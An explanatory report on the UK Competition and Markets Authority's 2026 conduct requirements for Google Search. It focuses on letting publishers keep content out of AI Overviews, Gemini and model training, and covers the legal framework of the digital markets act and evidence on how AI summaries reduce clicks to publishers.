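# The UK competition regulator's January 2026 consultation on rules for Google Search

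## What the CMA proposed, and how a web page reaches an AI answer

On 28 January 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition and consumer regulator, proposed four sets of binding rules for Google Search and asked for comments by 25 February. Google handles more than 90% of general search queries in the UK, according to the CMA. The CMA could propose the rules because in October 2025 it had given Google "strategic market status", a legal designation for very large firms with entrenched power in a digital activity. Each set of rules is legally known as a conduct requirement, and these were the first the CMA had proposed for any firm.

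The Publisher Requirement would let websites keep their content out of AI-written answers in Google Search, and out of the training of Google's AI models for use elsewhere, without losing their place in ordinary results. The Fair Ranking Requirement would make Google rank unpaid search results fairly, explain how it does so, and give businesses an effective way to complain. A user choice requirement would make Google show people on Android phones and in the Chrome browser a choice screen, where they pick their default search service from a list. Google already offers a tool for moving a person's search data to another company, and a data portability requirement would make offering it a legal duty.

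The CMA made three of the four proposals binding in June 2026, imposing the Publisher Requirement on 3 June and the rules on fair ranking and data portability on 17 June (CMA, 2026). In September it published a strengthened version of the fourth, the choice screen proposal, which it expects to decide on by the end of the year (CMA, 2026). According to *The publisher conduct requirement* (CMA, 2026), a short guide for website owners, Google must comply with the Publisher Requirement by 3 December 2026, but has three more months to build one part of it, a page-by-page control.

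The publisher proposal, the best known of the four, is based on the fact that Google collects a web page once and then uses the copy for several purposes.

### From the crawler to the results page

A reporter at an invented weekly newspaper, the Thornbeck Gazette, attends three council meetings and writes that the town's swimming pool will close on 31 March because the council cannot afford a new roof. The Gazette publishes the article on its website.

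Googlebot, Google's main crawler, eventually visits the Gazette's site. A crawler is a program that follows links across the web and copies the pages it finds. By long-standing convention, a site can turn crawlers away with a text file called robots.txt, which lists which crawlers may fetch which parts of the site. Crawlers that follow the convention read this file first. The Gazette, like nearly every site that wants readers, allows Googlebot.

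Google then adds the article to its index, a catalogue of pages. When somebody types a query, Google searches this index rather than the live web, so if the Gazette changes its instructions to Google, the change generally takes effect only when Googlebot next visits. A page outside the index cannot appear in the ordinary results or in the AI answers inside Google Search.

Now a resident types "Thornbeck pool closing". Google picks matching pages from the index and ranks them. The unpaid entries on the results page are called organic listings. Each has a title that links to the page and usually a snippet, a line or two of text from the page that helps people judge whether it is worth opening.

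If the resident clicks, the Gazette can show them an advertisement, offer them a subscription, or become a site they remember. This was the old exchange between Google and the web. The CMA's *Google's general search services* (2026), the overview paper for the consultation, describes how Google took content for search and publishers got value back in links and clicks. The exchange was never perfect for the Gazette, since a snippet containing "31 March" could satisfy a hurried reader without a click. But snippets are short, so readers still had to click to see most of the article.

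### Other uses of the same copy

Google now uses Googlebot's copy of a page for more than search listings. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), the January consultation paper on the publisher proposal, lists the other uses: AI features inside Google Search, AI products outside it, and the development of the models that power both. These uses involve two technical operations, training and grounding, which affect the Gazette in quite different ways.

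Training is how a developer makes a model. A language model such as Google's Gemini contains a very large number of parameters, which are numbers that determine what text it produces in response to an input. During training, a computer processes vast amounts of text and gradually adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. The pool article would be one text among an immense number, and its influence would be spread thinly across the parameters and hard to remove afterwards. Refusing training therefore mostly affects future models. Google's existing setting for this, Google-Extended, lets a site refuse the use of its content to train later generations of Gemini but does not change the present ones.

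Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works. The developer adjusts the parameters again using a smaller, more carefully chosen body of material, usually to make the model better at a particular job, such as condensing several web pages into one paragraph. Google could use newspaper articles for this too. In its June decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), the CMA counted fine-tuning as part of training. This fits how the two work, since both change the parameters.

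Grounding happens when somebody asks a question, and it doesn't change the model's parameters. Roughly, the system retrieves pages that seem relevant and passes text from them to the model along with the question. The model writes an answer based on what it has received, and the system attaches links to some of the sources. Google defines grounding as "the ability to connect model output to verifiable sources of information", as quoted in the trade paper Press Gazette (Tobitt, 2026, *Google ‘exploring updates’ to let publishers opt out of AI Overviews*). Google uses it to make the model less likely to invent things.

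Grounding is probably the more immediate concern for a newspaper. A model that finished training last year has no information about what Thornbeck council decided last week. Only retrieval can supply it, and the retrieved page may well be the Gazette's. Grounding is also easier to stop. Once Google stops retrieving the article, new answers no longer draw on it, whereas a trained model keeps whatever it learned.

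The two main search AI features, meaning generative AI inside Google Search, are AI Overviews and AI Mode. AI Overviews are summaries at the top of the ordinary results page, typically condensed from several sites. AI Mode is a conversational form of Search in which the reader can ask follow-up questions and the model's answer replaces the list of links as the main thing on the page. The broader AI services outside Search are Gemini, Google's chatbot, and Vertex AI, a platform other companies use to build products on Google's models. The CMA separates the two groups because Google's strategic market status covers the features inside Search but not Gemini or Vertex AI as products.

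AI Overviews have more than 2.5 billion users a month and AI Mode more than one billion, according to Google figures in InternetUA's *Британія першою надала видавцям право вийти з ШІ-пошуку Google* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the June decision. In May 2026 Google announced that it would add more AI to Search, including agents, AI systems that carry out tasks for a user.

### Where the click goes missing

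Suppose the Thornbeck resident searches again, and this time an AI Overview appears, stating that the pool will close on 31 March and that the council blames the cost of the roof. A link to the Gazette sits beside the text, and the paper's ordinary listing still appears further down the page. The resident already has the date they wanted, so they don't visit the Gazette's site, even though the Gazette paid for the reporting.

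In AI Mode the same thing can happen over a conversation, with the resident asking about season ticket refunds and the nearest other pool without opening any site. In the Gemini assistant, the resident may never see a Google results page. The Gazette loses no clicks when a model is trained on its page. It may lose them later, if the model has learned enough about a subject to answer questions without retrieving the page.

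Some readers will still click through to the article, perhaps to see how each councillor voted or because they distrust the summary. The link in the Overview may even introduce the newspaper to someone new. *英國要求Google提供AI Overviews獨立退出權限* (陳, 2026), published by the Taiwanese technology site iThome, reports 2025 figures from the Pew Research Center, a US research organisation. People clicked an ordinary result 8% of the time when an AI Overview appeared, compared with 15% when none did, and they clicked a source link inside the Overview only 1% of the time. According to InternetUA, Pew used the browsing records of 900 American adults.

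Searches that bring up an AI Overview differ from those that do not, so some of the gap between 8% and 15% could be due to the type of question rather than the Overview. Many may be simple factual questions, on which people might have clicked less anyway.

Google has run a randomised experiment that avoids this difficulty. For queries that would trigger an AI Overview, it showed the Overview in some cases and withheld it in others. The CMA reported that clicks to publishers' sites fell when the Overview appeared. It removed the size of the fall from the published version as confidential, so the only public figure comes from the weaker study. The CMA also reported that Overviews appeared on a minority of queries, which seems to partly explain why the fall across all searches differed from the fall on the affected ones.

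### One crawler, one decision

The Gazette can block Googlebot, which leaves Google without a fresh copy of the pool article to train on or retrieve. But Google then has no fresh copy to rank either, so the paper drops out of the search engine that most of its readers use.

Losing traffic from Google would be ruinous for most publishers. In data from 13 responses by news and press publishers, the CMA found that Google Search and Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles, together supplied 37% of their online referrals, more than all other outside sources combined. One publisher had estimated in an internal document that losing all its organic traffic would cost it about £5 million a year in advertising and subscriptions. The CMA concluded that publishers have "no realistic option" but to let Google crawl them.

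This is the central problem behind the Publisher Requirement, and it is as much about bargaining as technology. A supplier who dislikes a buyer's terms can ordinarily refuse to supply. The Gazette may be happy with the terms for search, where it gives a copy and gets visitors, but unhappy with the terms for AI answers, where it gives the same copy and gets fewer. Because a single crawler collects for both, the Gazette cannot allow one use and refuse the other at the point of crawling, so it has little to bargain with over the AI use alone. The CMA observed in a footnote that if Google ran a separate crawler for each purpose, a publisher could give or refuse consent for each when its pages are crawled.

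If a rival AI start-up sends its own crawler to the Gazette's website to collect text for a chatbot, the Gazette can block it without affecting how it appears in Google's results. The start-up must then pay for the content, persuade the paper in some other way, or do without. Google avoids this because its AI products can use content that publishers provided for search. The CMA saw two harms: publishers lose some of their ability to earn money from their work, and Google gets content on terms that competing AI developers cannot match.

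Google disputed that it had left publishers without choices. Ron Eden, a Google product manager quoted by Tobitt on the day of the announcement, pointed to a range of controls that the company had offered for years and said it was exploring a specific opt-out from AI features in Search. He also warned that new controls must not "break" Search by making it fragmented or confusing for users. Google's existing controls limit some uses of a page after it is crawled, but the CMA judged them insufficient, partly because the control that keeps a page's text out of AI Overviews also removes the snippet from its ordinary listing.

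### Who counts as a publisher

The CMA uses "publisher" to mean far more than newspapers, which have been the most vocal parties in the dispute. Its January draft covered any party that makes content available on the web to people in the UK who use Google. The final rule, in the CMA's *Notice under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, shortens this to "any party that makes content available on the web". The CMA adopted the same broad meaning in its consultation paper on ranking, *Fair ranking conduct requirement*, on the grounds that Google Search matters to virtually everyone who puts content online.

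So the Gazette is a publisher, and so are a university, a plumber with a page of advice on frozen pipes and a hobbyist who reviews fountain pens. The companies that responded to the consultation included the BBC and the Financial Times, but also Trainline, which sells rail tickets, and Yelp, which hosts reviews of local businesses.

The proposal's breadth makes it less precise, since the CMA's concern about news and democracy applies to the Gazette but hardly at all to the plumber, who may be glad to have an AI Overview repeat the advice and name the firm. A control that each site can use or ignore suits both better than a ban would, because the plumber can still let Google use the site's content in its AI features.

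The rule gives the publisher control only over Search Content, which it defines as publisher content that Google collects with Googlebot or any other crawler that does the same job for general search. This includes the article that Googlebot copied from the Gazette's website, but it would not include old print editions that the paper licensed to Google, because Google did not get them by crawling.

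The publisher also doesn't have to be British. The final rule dropped the draft's reference to the UK from the definition of a publisher and instead limited the rule to AI output shown to people in the UK. A newspaper in Toronto therefore has a right to withhold its articles from the AI answers that Google shows to people in the UK, but the rule gives it no such right over answers shown in Canada.

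## The legal power to set rules for Google

The CMA's power over how Google treats the Gazette comes from the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* (the Act), which Parliament passed in May 2024. The part on digital markets came into force on 1 January 2025. Under general competition law, the CMA mostly investigates what a firm has already done. The Act lets the CMA write rules in advance, for one firm at a time, without first showing that the firm broke any law.

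The CMA's *Strategic market status investigation into Google's general search services* (2025), the decision that gave Google strategic market status (SMS), traces the idea of SMS to a panel that the government set up in 2018 under the economist Jason Furman. The panel warned that many digital markets "tip" towards a few large firms, and it wanted an approach more flexible and timely than existing law. Parliament then required the CMA to designate a firm as having SMS before imposing any rule on it, and to justify each rule separately.

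### How a firm gets strategic market status

The CMA designates a firm for a particular "digital activity", such as running a search engine, rather than for its whole business. Under the Act, a digital activity is an internet service, a piece of digital content, or something a firm does to support either. The activity must have a link to the UK, for example a significant number of UK users. The CMA may treat two activities as one if they have similar purposes or work together. For Google, it combined general search, which returns information from the web on any subject, with the advertising sold alongside it.

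The digital activity plays the role that the "relevant market" plays in ordinary competition cases. In those cases, an authority decides which products compete by asking, for instance, where customers would go if a price rose. A CMA-led taskforce advised the government in 2020 that this method was too rigid for digital services, whose boundaries are unclear and change over time.

The CMA can set rules for a firm only if the firm's group has turnover above £1 billion in the UK or £25 billion worldwide. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported worldwide turnover of $350 billion for 2024, which the CMA converted to £273.8 billion.

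The CMA must then find that the firm has "substantial and entrenched market power" in the activity. To do this, it must look ahead at least five years and take account of developments it can foresee. According to the government's explanatory notes to the Act, the CMA need not show that the firm's power will definitely last that long.

The firm must also hold "a position of strategic significance". Any one of four things will do:

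- the firm has significant size or scale in the activity
- many other businesses use the activity to carry on their own
- the firm could extend its power into a range of other activities
- the firm can substantially influence how other businesses behave.

A firm can meet this test simply by being big, which is why market power is a separate condition.

The CMA has nine months to investigate, consult the public and decide whether to designate a company, with a possible extension of up to three months for special reasons. If it misses the deadline, the law treats it as having decided not to. A designation lasts five years, though the CMA can reopen it at any time.

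Designation does not itself impose any rules. When the CMA (2025) announced Google's designation, it stressed that it had made no finding of wrongdoing and that Google faced no immediate requirements. Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, by contrast, Google's status as a "gatekeeper" already subjects its search business to a range of obligations.

### What the CMA found about Google

The CMA opened the investigation, its first under the Act, on 14 January 2025. It obtained around 500 internal documents from Google and information from more than 80 other market participants. It designated Google on 10 October 2025, three days before the statutory deadline.

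There was strong evidence that Google had market power at the time. Among traditional search engines, it had held over 90% of UK general search for at least 15 years. Microsoft's Bing, the next largest, had less than 5%. More than 200,000 UK firms had together spent over £10 billion on Google search advertising in the previous year.

The CMA concluded that this position would probably last at least another five years. Google is the default search engine on most devices, partly because it pays Apple large sums, and it owns the Android operating system and the Chrome browser. It also has more advertisers than its rivals and far more data on what people search for and click on.

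AI assistants made the forecast harder. ChatGPT received one to two billion UK queries in June 2025, according to a range the CMA published based on OpenAI's data. The CMA estimated that Google Search handled five to ten queries per person per day, or very roughly 10 to 20 billion a month. ChatGPT was therefore already handling about a tenth of Google's volume, although people also use it for tasks that a search engine doesn't do, such as drafting emails and writing code.

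The CMA counted a query to an assistant as a search only if the assistant grounded its answer using search infrastructure. On that measure, use of assistants was low, and Google kept more than 90% of queries even with them included. The measure probably misses some competition, because someone who asks ChatGPT for the boiling point of ethanol may get an answer without any retrieval and never go to Google. But the CMA also had reason to think that Google could defend its position, since Google was building generative AI into Search and had its own assistant. The CMA treated assistants as an emerging threat with an uncertain future, and did not consider them a reason to hold back.

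That seems a fair reading of the evidence from mid-2025. It is also the part of the decision most likely to look wrong later, because the CMA was forecasting to 2030 in a field that changes within months.

### Why AI Overviews are in and Gemini is out

The CMA's designation covers Google Search, however people reach it, and all the information it returns. It therefore includes AI Overviews and AI Mode, which answer searches with AI-written text. If the CMA had excluded these answers, its powers would have shrunk each time Google replaced links with AI text.

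The decision on the Gemini assistant was closer. The CMA found that Gemini uses Google Search results as one of many inputs, and that some people sometimes use it much like a search engine. But the evidence was mixed, and assistants as a group were still a small, new and fast-changing business. The CMA left Gemini out because of how Google offered it and how people used it at the time. It could later bring in the uses of Gemini that amount to general search, but only after a public consultation.

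Publishers obtained clarification that the designation covers the News tab and the Top Stories panel in Google Search, as well as Discover. It does not cover Google News, a smaller standalone product.

### The roadmap and the government's steer

Once the CMA has designated a firm, it can choose which problems to tackle, if any. Businesses wanted some warning of what it would choose. According to the CMA's case page for the investigation, *Google's general search and search advertising services*, chief executive Sarah Cardell announced in March 2025 that the CMA would add a published roadmap to its designation investigations. The roadmap would show which issues the CMA expected to take up early, which it would put aside and which it had yet to decide on.

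The CMA published its roadmap for search on 24 June 2025, together with its proposal to designate Google. The roadmap covered the first half of any designation period (CMA, 2025), which turned out to mean until about April 2028. The CMA put four measures in "Category 1", its early priorities, and these became the four proposals of January 2026. The roadmap sets out the CMA's intentions but has no legal force, so the CMA must still meet every legal test before it imposes a rule.

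Ministers influence what the CMA works on through the "strategic steer", a statement of the priorities they want it to bear in mind. The steer issued in May 2025 put economic growth and investment first. Under its principles for choosing work, the CMA considers whether an action fits its strategy, having regard to the steer, and how much good the action would do. It also considers whether another body is better placed to act, whether the CMA has the staff, and what could go wrong. The steer can therefore make the CMA more or less willing to start work on a rule, but it does not change the legal tests for imposing one.

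### The tests for each rule

A conduct requirement must serve at least one of three objectives in section 19 of the Act. All three concern "users or potential users" of the designated activity, a phrase broad enough to include businesses as well as consumers.

- Fair dealing means that users get fair treatment and can deal with the firm on reasonable terms.
- Open choices means that they can choose freely and easily between the firm's services and those of others.
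- Trust and transparency means that they have the information they need to understand the service and decide whether and how to use it.

These objectives are broad, so section 20 adds a closed list of permitted types of rule. Five types require a firm to do something, such as trade on fair and reasonable terms, handle complaints effectively or give notice of important changes. The other eight prohibit conduct, such as a firm favouring its own products, restricting interoperability or "using data unfairly". A rule that fits none of the thirteen types is unlawful. Ministers can change the list by regulations, but only with Parliament's approval.

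The CMA must also have regard to the likely benefits for consumers, direct or indirect. A rule that helps businesses can therefore be justified if consumers benefit indirectly. For the Publisher Requirement, the CMA expected more and better web content, AI answers that were easier to check, and stronger competition among AI services.

Finally, the rule must be proportionate. The Act leaves that word undefined, and the CMA has set out a four-part test in its guidance, which needed ministerial approval. A proportionate rule:

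- is effective in achieving its aim
- is no more onerous than it needs to be
- is the least onerous option, where several would be equally effective
- does not cause disadvantages out of proportion to the aim.

The CMA considered making Google use separate crawlers for search and AI when it compared equally effective options. It usually judges the size of costs and benefits "in the round", using whatever numbers and other evidence it has, rather than trying to put precise figures on them.

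Before imposing a rule, the CMA must consult the public under section 24. It has to publish the proposed rule or a description of it, say which permitted type it falls under and give its reasons. The same duty applies when it wants to vary a rule, because the Act treats varying a rule as imposing one. The Act allowed the CMA to consult on rules for Google at the same time as on the designation, but the CMA waited until Google had SMS.

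### The Publisher Requirement as a worked example

When the CMA imposed the Publisher Requirement, it named two objectives for the whole rule (fair dealing, and trust and transparency) but matched the permitted types to particular paragraphs. The last column below gives the objective that each part most naturally serves.

| Part of the rule | Permitted type | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Controls for withholding content from AI, and a ban on getting round them (paragraphs 3 to 5) | Section 20(3)(d): stopping a firm from requiring or incentivising users of one product to use another alongside it | Fair dealing |
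| Ban on penalising publishers that use the controls (paragraph 9) | Section 20(3)(d) | Fair dealing |
| Explanations of how Google uses content and what the controls do (paragraph 6) | Section 20(2)(c): clear, relevant, accurate and accessible information; section 20(2)(e): presenting options so that users can make informed decisions | Trust and transparency |
| Figures on how people engage with a publisher's content in search AI features (paragraph 7) | Section 20(2)(c) | Trust and transparency |
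| Clear and accurate attribution, with an explanation of how Google provides it (paragraph 8) | Section 20(2)(c) | Trust and transparency |

Section 20(3)(d) deals with what competition lawyers call tying, where a firm makes customers take one product to get another. The wording is slightly awkward here because, in everyday speech, the Gazette doesn't "use" AI Overviews when Google includes its article in them. But the situation is close enough to tying for the CMA's reading to make sense, since the Gazette uses Google Search to reach readers and could not appear there on normal terms without also supplying Google's AI.

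The Fair Ranking Requirement pursues the same two objectives by different means. The CMA's *Fair ranking CR notice* lists section 20(2)(d) among the requirement's permitted types. Under that section, Google must explain changes and give reasonable notice before making them.

### Can a rule about search reach Gemini?

The Publisher Requirement lets publishers keep their articles out of the Gemini assistant and Vertex AI, although neither is part of the activity for which Google has been designated as having strategic market status. At first this seems to exceed the regulator's powers, because section 19 allows rules only on a firm's conduct "in relation to" its designated activity.

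The CMA's answer depends on where the content came from. The rule applies only to Search Content, and crawling the Gazette's site to collect it is part of running a search engine. If Google then passes the article to Gemini, it is using content it got through its position in search. The CMA said it was concerned about Google's ability to benefit from that position when competing with other AI products.

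The wording of the Act supports this. The ban on tying in section 20(3)(d) refers to the firm's "other products", so Parliament must have expected some rules to affect them. Section 20(3)(c) goes further and allows rules about a firm's other activities where these would materially strengthen its position in the designated one, though the CMA did not rely on that provision here. The CMA had already taken a similar view of Google News in the designation decision, when it kept open the option of intervening if Google used its position in search to give that product an unfair advantage.

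The CMA could not use the same argument to regulate, for example, how Gemini answers medical questions. The duties to attribute content and supply engagement figures apply only to the AI features inside Search. Outside Search, Google must provide the controls and explain them. With those limits, the CMA's reading seems sound, though Google could still argue that "in relation to" should be read more narrowly.

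### What happens if Google breaks a rule

Under the CMA's notice of 3 June 2026, the Publisher Requirement comes into force six months after that date, and the page-by-page control nine months after it. The CMA can enforce each part only once it is in force. The rule runs until the designation ends on 10 October 2030, unless the CMA changes or revokes it earlier. If the CMA designates Google again, it can carry the rule over.

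Under the Act, the CMA can open a conduct investigation when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. It must consider Google's response and publish its findings within six months, though it can extend this deadline in limited circumstances. If it finds a breach, it can order Google to stop, to prevent a repeat and to address the damage. In urgent cases it can make an interim order while it is still investigating. It can also accept a binding commitment from Google instead of completing the investigation.

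Google would have one unusual defence, the countervailing benefits exemption. Suppose the Gazette opts out and Google goes on using its flood warnings in AI Overviews, arguing that this keeps people safe. The CMA would have to close the case if Google persuaded it that:

- the conduct benefits users of search
- the benefits outweigh the harm to competition
- users could not get the benefits without the conduct
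- the conduct is proportionate to them
- the conduct does not eliminate or prevent effective competition.

The law would then treat Google as not having broken the rule. All five conditions must hold, and the flood warnings might well fail the third, since Google could show a prominent link to the Gazette instead.

If a firm breaks a conduct requirement without reasonable excuse, the CMA can fine it up to 10% of its group's worldwide turnover. For Alphabet, the maximum would be about £27 billion, based on 2024 figures. The CMA can add daily fines of up to 5% of daily turnover, or about £37 million for Alphabet, if a firm fails to comply with an enforcement order or a commitment.

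Anyone who loses money because of a breach, including a publisher, can sue for damages or an injunction without relying on the CMA to enforce the rules. If the CMA has already found a breach and its decision is final, the court must accept that finding, so a publisher would mainly have to prove its loss.

### The final offer mechanism

The Act's most distinctive power allows the CMA to settle disputes over payment. The CMA can require the designated firm to name the payment terms it considers fair, and invite the other side to do the same. It must then choose one of the two offers, normally within six months, and cannot impose a compromise. An extreme offer is likely to lose, so each side has a reason to be moderate. If only one side submits an offer, the CMA must impose that one, unless circumstances have materially changed. Publishers can submit an offer as a group in some cases.

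Parliament made the final offer mechanism a last resort. The CMA would first need to impose a rule, permitted by section 20(2)(a), requiring the firm to trade on fair and reasonable terms. The firm would have to break that rule, receive an enforcement order and then breach the order by failing to agree fair payment. Even then, the CMA could use the mechanism only if none of its other powers would solve the problem in a reasonable time.

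No part of the Publisher Requirement is based on section 20(2)(a), so breaching the requirement cannot lead to a final offer. The CMA would need a new rule before it could use the final offer mechanism to settle what Google pays for news.

### Appeals and the CMA's discretion

Google, or anyone else with a sufficient interest, can challenge the CMA's decisions in the Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist court. For most decisions, including designations and conduct requirements, the Tribunal applies judicial review principles. Broadly, it asks whether the CMA acted lawfully, fairly and rationally, not whether it would have made the same choice. If the CMA did not, the Tribunal can cancel the decision and send it back to the CMA. A challenged rule stays in force during the case unless the Tribunal directs otherwise. Appeals against fines follow a separate route.

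The CMA describes the activity, makes the five-year forecast, chooses which problem to address and writes the rule. The same regulator later investigates breaches, rules on Google's defence and sets the fine. Terms such as "fair" and "reasonable" give it discretion at each stage, and a court that defers to its judgement on the merits will not often narrow them.

The discretion also means that Google can face duties its rivals do not. Google told the CMA that parts of the Publisher Requirement could "place Google under heavier restrictions than its close AI rivals". The International Center for Law and Economics, an American research group, said that Google would need publishers' effective consent for grounding, while other AI developers would only have to follow general copyright law. The CMA replied that the rule deals with problems arising from Google's position in search. The Act is designed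 to put rules on firms with unusual power, so unequal treatment is expected. The objection is stronger for Gemini, which competes in a field where the CMA has not found that Google has such power.

The CMA faces several checks before a rule takes effect. It can impose only the types of rule on a closed list, and it must publish its reasons and consult. Consultation can change the result. After Google objected, the CMA dropped its expectation that the company would publish figures on the factual accuracy of its AI answers. The CMA's staff also cannot take the main decisions alone. When a committee takes them, at least half its members must come from outside the staff. In the Google investigation, three of the five decision makers came from outside the staff.

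Publishers also have reason to dislike the CMA's discretion, because it allows the CMA to do nothing. The Act does not require the CMA to impose any particular rule on Google, including one on payment. A publisher could ask the Tribunal to review a refusal to act, but it would have to show that the refusal was unlawful or irrational, and the CMA could cite its priorities and limited staff.

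## Google's existing publisher settings and the evidence that they fell short

To justify the Publisher Requirement, the CMA had to show that Google's existing settings did not give publishers enough choice. The CMA's *Consultation* (2026) on the publisher proposal describes the three main settings: noindex, nosnippet and Google-Extended. The Gazette could have applied any of them to its swimming pool article.

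### The three settings

Publishers put these instructions in one of two places. The robots.txt file suits instructions about the whole site or a folder within it, which the CMA calls a directory. A meta tag, a line of code in a page that readers don't see, suits instructions about that page alone.

| Setting | Where it goes | What it stops | What it leaves open | Cost to the publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
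| noindex | Meta tag | Ordinary listings, AI Overviews and AI Mode | Possibly training, which Google handles through Google-Extended | The page disappears from Google Search |
| nosnippet | Meta tag | Snippets, and use of the page in AI Overviews and AI Mode | Training of Gemini models, and AI products outside Search | A listing without a description, which attracts fewer clicks |
| Google-Extended | robots.txt | Training of future Gemini models, and grounding in the Gemini apps and Vertex AI | AI Overviews, AI Mode and the fine-tuning of models inside Search | No loss of ranking, according to Google, but less presence in Gemini |

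If the Gazette adds noindex to the pool article, Googlebot still fetches the page, but Google leaves it out of the index. Noindex suits pages that a site's owner doesn't want searchers to find, such as order confirmations. For a newspaper that wants readers, it is as harmful as blocking Googlebot. A publisher can also use Search Console, Google's free tool for site owners, to block a page temporarily without waiting for Googlebot to return.

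With nosnippet, Google still links to the article in its results but shows no text from it. Google told the CMA that Search does not use such pages to create AI Overviews. Tobitt reported that Google also points publishers to a related instruction, data-nosnippet, which can cover just part of a page. In theory, the Gazette could use it to leave one teaser sentence available for the snippet and block the rest. But Google normally picks snippet text to suit the query, so one fixed teaser would probably serve many searchers badly.

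Google-Extended is an instruction about how Google may use a page, although it looks like the name of a crawler in the robots.txt file. Googlebot still collects the page. The setting covers training and grounding as a single choice, so the Gazette cannot refuse training while remaining a source for Gemini's answers. It has no effect on AI Overviews or AI Mode, and it does not stop Google from using a page to fine-tune the AI models inside Search, although those models derive from the Gemini family.

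The Gazette could have used nosnippet and Google-Extended together to stay in the search results while refusing nearly every AI use that worried the CMA, apart from fine-tuning inside Search. The CMA's case therefore depended mainly on its claims that nosnippet reduces clicks too much and that publishers had good reason to be unsure about Google-Extended.

### The price of a missing snippet

The main public evidence on nosnippet comes from Google. In February 2019 the EU was debating a copyright law that would let press publishers refuse or charge for online use of their content. Google opposed parts of the law in a blog post, "Now is the time to fix the EU copyright directive". The post reported that when Google showed less detail about publishers' pages in its results, traffic to those publishers fell by 45%.

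Google had an incentive to publish a large figure at the time because it wanted publishers to see what they could lose. Seven years later, the CMA used the same figure to argue that publishers would lose too much by using the only setting that kept their pages out of AI Overviews without removing them from Search.

The 45% is only a rough guide to what a publisher would lose by using nosnippet now. The CMA described the listings in Google's test as "broadly in line with" nosnippet listings, so they were not identical. Google also ran the test before it added generative AI to Search, when the results page looked quite different. The CMA's summary does not say whether Google cut the detail for every publisher at once. If it did, the figure could understate the risk to a publisher acting alone, since in that case readers would see the Gazette's bare title next to a rival's full listing.

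The study is good evidence that snippets are more than a minor convenience. It has less bearing on ranking. The CMA thought nosnippet was likely to affect both a page's ranking and its traffic, but its reason, that readers lose the text that helps them choose, explains only the effect on traffic. The CMA also cited internal Google data on the subject and removed it from the published version.

### Doubts about Google-Extended

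Google listed the products that Google-Extended covers: the Gemini apps, the Vertex AI interface for Gemini, and a Vertex AI service that grounds answers in Google Search. Several publishers told the CMA that they could not tell which services the list left out or how it would change as Google launched new ones. If Google released a travel assistant outside Search, for example, a publisher that had already blocked Google-Extended would not know whether the block applied to the assistant.

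Google said that Google-Extended already addressed concerns about the use of content outside Search. In its June decision, the CMA kept Google-Extended but told Google to describe the setting's scope without relying on product names.

The CMA also found that sites block Google-Extended less often than they block similar crawlers from rivals, such as OpenAI's GPTBot. Its evidence came from an internal Google document and from Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites. A few publishers said uncertainty about how the setting works had influenced their decision not to use it. Another said the risk of unintended consequences was too great given Google's market power.

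This fits the CMA's theory that publishers hold back because they fear losing search traffic. Google says it does not use Google-Extended as a ranking signal, but publishers cannot easily confirm this, and a mistake could be expensive. Other possible explanations are that refusing Google-Extended does not keep a page out of AI Overviews, and that some sites may want Gemini to cite them. The CMA published no refusal rates, so it is hard to judge how much there is to explain. Cloudflare also has an interest in the finding because it wants Google to use separate crawlers, although Google's own document suggested the same thing.

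### How much traffic comes from Google

In the CMA's data from 13 news and press publishers, Google supplied 37% of online referrals, with about 28% coming from Search and 9% from Discover. This was more than all other outside sources combined, so the total must include people who go directly to a publisher's site.

Thirteen responses from one industry show that Google matters greatly to news publishers, but they cannot provide a reliable figure for other websites, such as a plumber's or a university's. There may also be large differences among news publishers that the responses don't reflect. One publisher told the CMA that many smaller publishers have little direct traffic, and that some could collapse if Google stopped sending them readers.

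Google has also been testing AI summaries in Discover, though not in the UK when the CMA wrote its paper. Newspapers could therefore face the same problem in a feed that people read without searching for anything.

Whether AI Overviews take clicks away is a separate matter, and it needs evidence that compares similar searches with and without an Overview.

### What AI Overviews do to clicks

Google made that comparison in a randomised experiment, but the CMA withheld the size of the fall. It also reported that the click-through rate on links inside AI Overviews (the share of times people see a link and click it) more than doubled between August 2024 and June 2025. It did not give either rate, so the later one could still be very low.

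The best public measurement comes from a similar experiment by outsiders. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer. Each participant installed a browser extension that recorded their searches and clicks for up to two weeks in January and February 2026. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three groups. The first group saw Google as normal. For the second, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the space. For the third, it sent every search to AI Mode.

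Google produced an Overview for about 42% of the searches in the study. On those searches, people who saw the Overview made 0.38 clicks on unpaid results per search, 38% fewer than the 0.61 among people for whom the extension had hidden it. Their searches also ended without any click 33% more often. On searches that did not trigger an Overview, the two groups clicked at about the same rate, which is good evidence that the Overviews caused the difference. People did not search more often when they saw Overviews, so extra searches did not make up for the lost clicks.

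The effect came mainly from Overviews at the top of the page, and the first three results lost the most clicks. People who stayed in the AI Mode group clicked through to publishers far less than the normal group did. But many people left or found ways around the extension, so Agarwal and Sen treated the AI Mode group's results as exploratory.

In a later article for ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, Agarwal and Sen gave slightly higher estimates of 39.8% fewer clicks and 34.5% more searches that ended without a click. They also found that links inside the Overviews supplied only about 8% of all clicks. The study's design is strong, but its participants were paid volunteers recruited through a survey platform, and it did not cover phones. The effect on British phone users could be larger or smaller.

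*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) used Wikipedia to study a much larger number of visits. Google made AI Overviews a standard part of Search in the United States in May 2024, but not in the EU until 2025. The paper therefore compared monthly visits from search engines to English articles with those to the German and French versions of the same articles, from December 2023 to December 2024. Each comparison covered about 500,000 pairs of articles. Search traffic to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and by 4.82% relative to the French.

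This method, known as difference-in-differences, removes the effect of changes that affected all the language versions equally, but it cannot rule out other changes that affected only English readers during the same months. Wikipedia is also an unusual publisher because it ranks high in ordinary search results and AI summaries cite it often.

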